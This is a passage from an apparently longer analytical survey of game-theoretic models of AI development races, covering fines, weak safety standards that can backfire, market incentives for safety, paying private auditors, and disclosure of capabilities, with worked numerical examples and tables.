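At a risk of 0.7, the fine for copying firms can be temporary, because once more than 82% of firms are Safe, they earn more than Unsafe firms even without it. At a risk of 0.6, the regulator can never repeal the fine, because a lone Unsafe firm would then earn more than its Safe rivals.

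An Unsafe race takes two thirds as long as a Safe one, so fines of 0.10 and 0.20 per step add up to about 7% and 13% of the prize. But a firm that suffers a setback has nothing left to pay a fine with. If the regulator can collect only from the 40% of Unsafe firms that avoid a setback, the total fines have to rise to about 17% and 33% of the prize to keep the same average per Unsafe firm.

A calculating firm also needs the larger fine of 0.20 if it thinks its rival is equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe, because it then makes the same comparison as a copying firm. A smaller fine could be enough if the announcement made the calculating firm more confident that its rival would be Safe. The announcement wouldn't have this effect on copying firms, which respond only to earnings.

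The gap between 0.10 and 0.20 comes from the assumption that a Safe firm gets nothing when its Unsafe rival fails. If the Safe firm takes the prize in that case, and setbacks hit Unsafe firms independently, a Safe firm earns 0.6 against an Unsafe rival, and two Unsafe firms earn 0.48 each. Any fine above 0.10 then moves copying firms to Safe from any starting mix. Before recommending the larger fine, an analyst should therefore find out who would take over the market after a failure. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models of AI regulation largely assume winner-takes-all races, and that real development need not follow that pattern.

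An experience-led firm also responds to how often it is fined, so small, frequent fines work better on it than large, rare ones. A guaranteed fine of 0.2 and a 20% chance of a fine of 1 cost the same on average. But under the second scheme, about a third of firms would get through five Unsafe races without paying anything, and they would have reason to conclude from their own records that the fine didn't matter.

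### Common rules and weak standards

A binding common rule removes Unsafe from the options of the firms it covers, so their behaviour no longer depends on how they make decisions. The models are still needed to predict what the firms it leaves out will do. Suppose a rule covers all but one firm in a large industry. At a risk of 0.6, the remaining firm earns 0.6 by staying Unsafe and 0.5 by becoming Safe, so it stays Unsafe whether it calculates or copies. At a risk of 0.7, it would earn only 0.45 by staying Unsafe, so it becomes Safe in either case. A calculating firm would switch when the rule took effect, while a copying firm would switch after comparing earnings.

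Many real rules set a minimum level of safety instead of banning a practice. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low minimum can reduce safety when two firms share the work. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a second firm adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. The developer moves first, and the two divide the revenue.

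In their main example, revenue rises one for one with safety, the firms split it equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer adds y and the finished product has safety t, the payoffs from safety are

developer: t/2 − y²

adapter: t/2 − (t − y)².

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, so the finished product has a level of 0.5. Each firm stops there because a little more safety would cost it as much as its half of the extra revenue.

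Now suppose the law requires a safety level of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. If the developer adds nothing, the adapter has to supply the whole 0.4. The developer then earns 0.20 at no cost, compared with 0.19 before, so it adds nothing and total safety falls.

| Minimum for the finished product | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Total safety | Developer's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
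|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |

The rule reduces safety if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5, by as much as a quarter. In the last row, the adapter loses money on safety but stays in business because it earns 0.19 from improving the product's performance.

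A minimum for the developer alone never backfires. Minimums for both firms can raise both payoffs. If the developer must reach 0.3 and the finished product 0.6, each firm adds 0.3 and earns 0.21. Neither would add that much voluntarily, because each would rather save its own costs and share the revenue from the other's work. But minimums for both firms can backfire if the developer's is too low. With minimums of 0.1 and 0.45, the developer cuts its contribution to 0.1 and total safety falls to 0.45.

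Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs, some weak standard reduces safety whenever both firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. In their simulations, this still happened when the firms could negotiate how to split the revenue.

All of this assumes that the developer foresees the adapter's response. A developer might instead learn by making small changes and watching its profit. With a minimum of 0.4, if the developer cuts its contribution slightly from 0.25, the adapter still adds its usual 0.25, so revenue falls and the developer earns slightly less. The developer gains only if it cuts its contribution below about 0.11. A firm that experiments in small steps would reverse its cuts long before that, so the minimum would have no effect. A developer that copies others would make the cut only after seeing another developer profit from it.

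The strategic prediction is more plausible here because the developer can read the adapter's obligations in the law, so it needs much less foresight than a firm trying to predict a rival's every move in a race. Developers that learn from experience may still respond more slowly than the model implies, so an early evaluation of a weak standard could miss the harm.

### When accidents make safety profitable

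*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar supply chain and finds no backfiring. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The agencies, not the provider, bear the penalties or loss of reputation from these accidents. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

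Each agency works towards a target level of safety,

target = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here b measures how much accidents cost, A measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of safety data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 1, quadrupling the cost of accidents doubles the target. Safety is profitable even if no regulator asks for it, because accidents are expensive for the firm that has them.

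If the target is 100 and the provider's work counts for 40, each agency adds 60. If the provider's contribution fell to 20, each agency would add 80. A legal minimum below 100 leaves the total at 100, because agencies already make up any shortfall. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the adapter adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so the law lets the developer shift work onto the adapter. An analyst could tell which description fits an industry by checking whether adapters do less safety work when the underlying model becomes safer.

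Competition gives each agency a reason to invest more than would be best for the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. But more competitors also leave each agency with fewer sales, and so with fewer accidents to prevent. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to moderately similar products (a substitutability of 0.5) with β = 1, scaled so that the agencies' target in a two-firm market is 100.

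| Competing agencies | Target they choose | Target that would maximise industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |

With five agencies, competition pushes safety further above the industry's preferred level, yet each agency's target is lower than it was with two. Whether competition raises safety spending therefore depends on whether the baseline is the industry's preferred level or a market with fewer agencies. If the number of agencies keeps growing, the provider eventually takes over the safety work because one improvement to its model benefits every customer. Total safety then rises again.

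In the model, the effect of liability and subsidies also depends on which firms they apply to. If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety stays the same. New liability raises safety if investment can prevent most of the accidents it covers. Otherwise it mainly makes the product less profitable, and firms invest less. A subsidy to the provider leaves total safety unchanged as long as the agencies are topping up safety to their target, because they cut their own contribution by the same amount. A subsidy that halves the agencies' data costs raises the target by 41% if β is 1.

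An experience-led agency might find roughly the same target by trial and error, because chatbot mistakes are frequent and their consequences soon show up. The two families' predictions should differ much more on liability for rare disasters, because a calculating firm responds when the law passes, while an experience-led firm may not respond until it has paid damages. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that safety work never makes the product less useful. It also has no race to finish first, so it offers little support for relying on the market where safety work would make a firm lose its lead.

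Subsidies can also fund research that makes the technology itself less dangerous, but in a race such research can backfire. Suppose it cuts the risk of a setback from Unsafe development in the reference race from 0.8 to 0.6. At 0.8, all-Safe is an equilibrium and copying favours it. At 0.6, firms of both kinds become Unsafe, so each firm's risk of a setback rises from 0 to 0.6. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe discuss this problem, known as risk compensation, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states racing to deploy a risky technology. An experience-led firm would be slower to exploit the improvement, since it would first have to try Unsafe development and avoid a setback.

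### Paying the auditors

An audit deters firms only if the auditor looks hard enough to find problems. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds auditors to the copying model of Han and colleagues. It examines a proposal for "regulatory markets", in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to check that the companies meet them. In the simulations, 50 companies and 50 regulators copy more successful members of their own group.

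A high-quality regulator spends 1 on better tools and staff and catches an Unsafe company 60% of the time, while a low-quality one spends nothing extra and catches nobody. A caught company must slow to half the speed of Safe development. In the reference race with a risk of 0.6, a high-quality regulator cuts an Unsafe company's payoff against a Safe rival from 0.60 to about 0.44. It also raises a Safe company's payoff against an Unsafe rival from 0 to 0.40, because the rival may be slowed. Being Safe is then the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine would have to exceed 0.30 to have the same effect.

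The difficulty is getting regulators to make the effort. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay them, each worth 1.2 per company in their main example. With a bounty, a regulator is paid only for catching an Unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses Unsafe behaviour. The table shows what regulators earn after costs.

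| What companies do | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always Unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Companies in the model can see how good their regulator is, so many learn the behaviour in the last row. A high-quality regulator has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. Regulators then stop investing in quality, and companies go back to being Unsafe. A larger bounty wouldn't solve this, because it would still pay nothing once deterrence worked. The vigilant payment rewards deterrence, so high quality is worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of 1.

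Bova and colleagues solve the model with calculating regulators and with copying ones. Under the bounty, both kinds choose low quality. Under the vigilant payment, calculating regulators invest in high quality wherever this would deter companies, while many but not all copying regulators do. This shortfall is partly due to complacency. If companies drift into being Safe regardless of who regulates them, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one 0.2, so regulators copy the low-quality ones until Unsafe development returns. Both versions of the model favour the vigilant payment, but a government that assumed calculating regulators would expect too much from it.

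Both solutions assume that the government eventually discovers every miss. If it discovers only a fraction d, a low-quality regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time, and high quality is more profitable only if 1.2 × d exceeds 1, so the government would have to find at least 83% of the misses. Raising the payment to 2, twice the regulators' extra cost, would lower this to 50%. A government that could detect that many misses on its own might not need private regulators.

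Bova and colleagues prefer regulatory markets to a single government regulator with the same 60% detection rate. The government regulator would stop Unsafe development throughout the dilemma zone, but it would also slow companies at low risks, where they earn more by being Unsafe. Private regulators mostly give up in those cases. This advantage shrinks when Bova and colleagues add a harm to outsiders worth 20% of the benefit of having AI early. Over-regulation then matters less, though regulatory markets also improve welfare in a wider range of cases.

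### Disclosing capabilities

Disclosure raises risk in some strategic models and lowers it in others because the models let firms respond to the information in different ways. In the models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each player chooses its safety level once, so disclosure raises the risk if it shows that rivals are close and lowers it if it shows that they are far apart.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms can act again after learning something. Disclosure helps in this model when the hazard is intermediate, because it leaves a firm less time to build a secret lead. When firms can only stop permanently, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster news can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. An analyst therefore needs to know what a disclosure rule would reveal, and whether firms could still respond before the race was decided.

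A disclosure rule that makes calculating firms safer can make experience-led firms more reckless. Suppose a rule reveals that the leader's advantage in Armstrong and colleagues' model is 0.5, when the leader had believed it was 0.2. With enmity at 0.5, a calculating leader would raise its safety level from 0.4 to 1. An experience-led leader would change nothing, because it is already meeting its target of being first. An experience-led follower would see that it had missed that target by more than it thought and would try to speed up development, perhaps by shortening tests.

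In Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, people responded more clearly to a rival's Unsafe choice than to falling behind. Publishing examples of rivals cutting corners may therefore be riskier than publishing how capable their systems are, unless a penalty follows.

Reports of near misses would give experience-led firms more useful evidence to learn from. If each of five firms has a 20% chance of a near miss each year, a firm that sees only its own record has a 20% chance of a warning in a given year. If all five share their reports, and the near misses are independent, that chance rises to 67%. A calculating firm would raise its estimate of the danger if reports were more frequent than it had expected, and lower it if they were less frequent.
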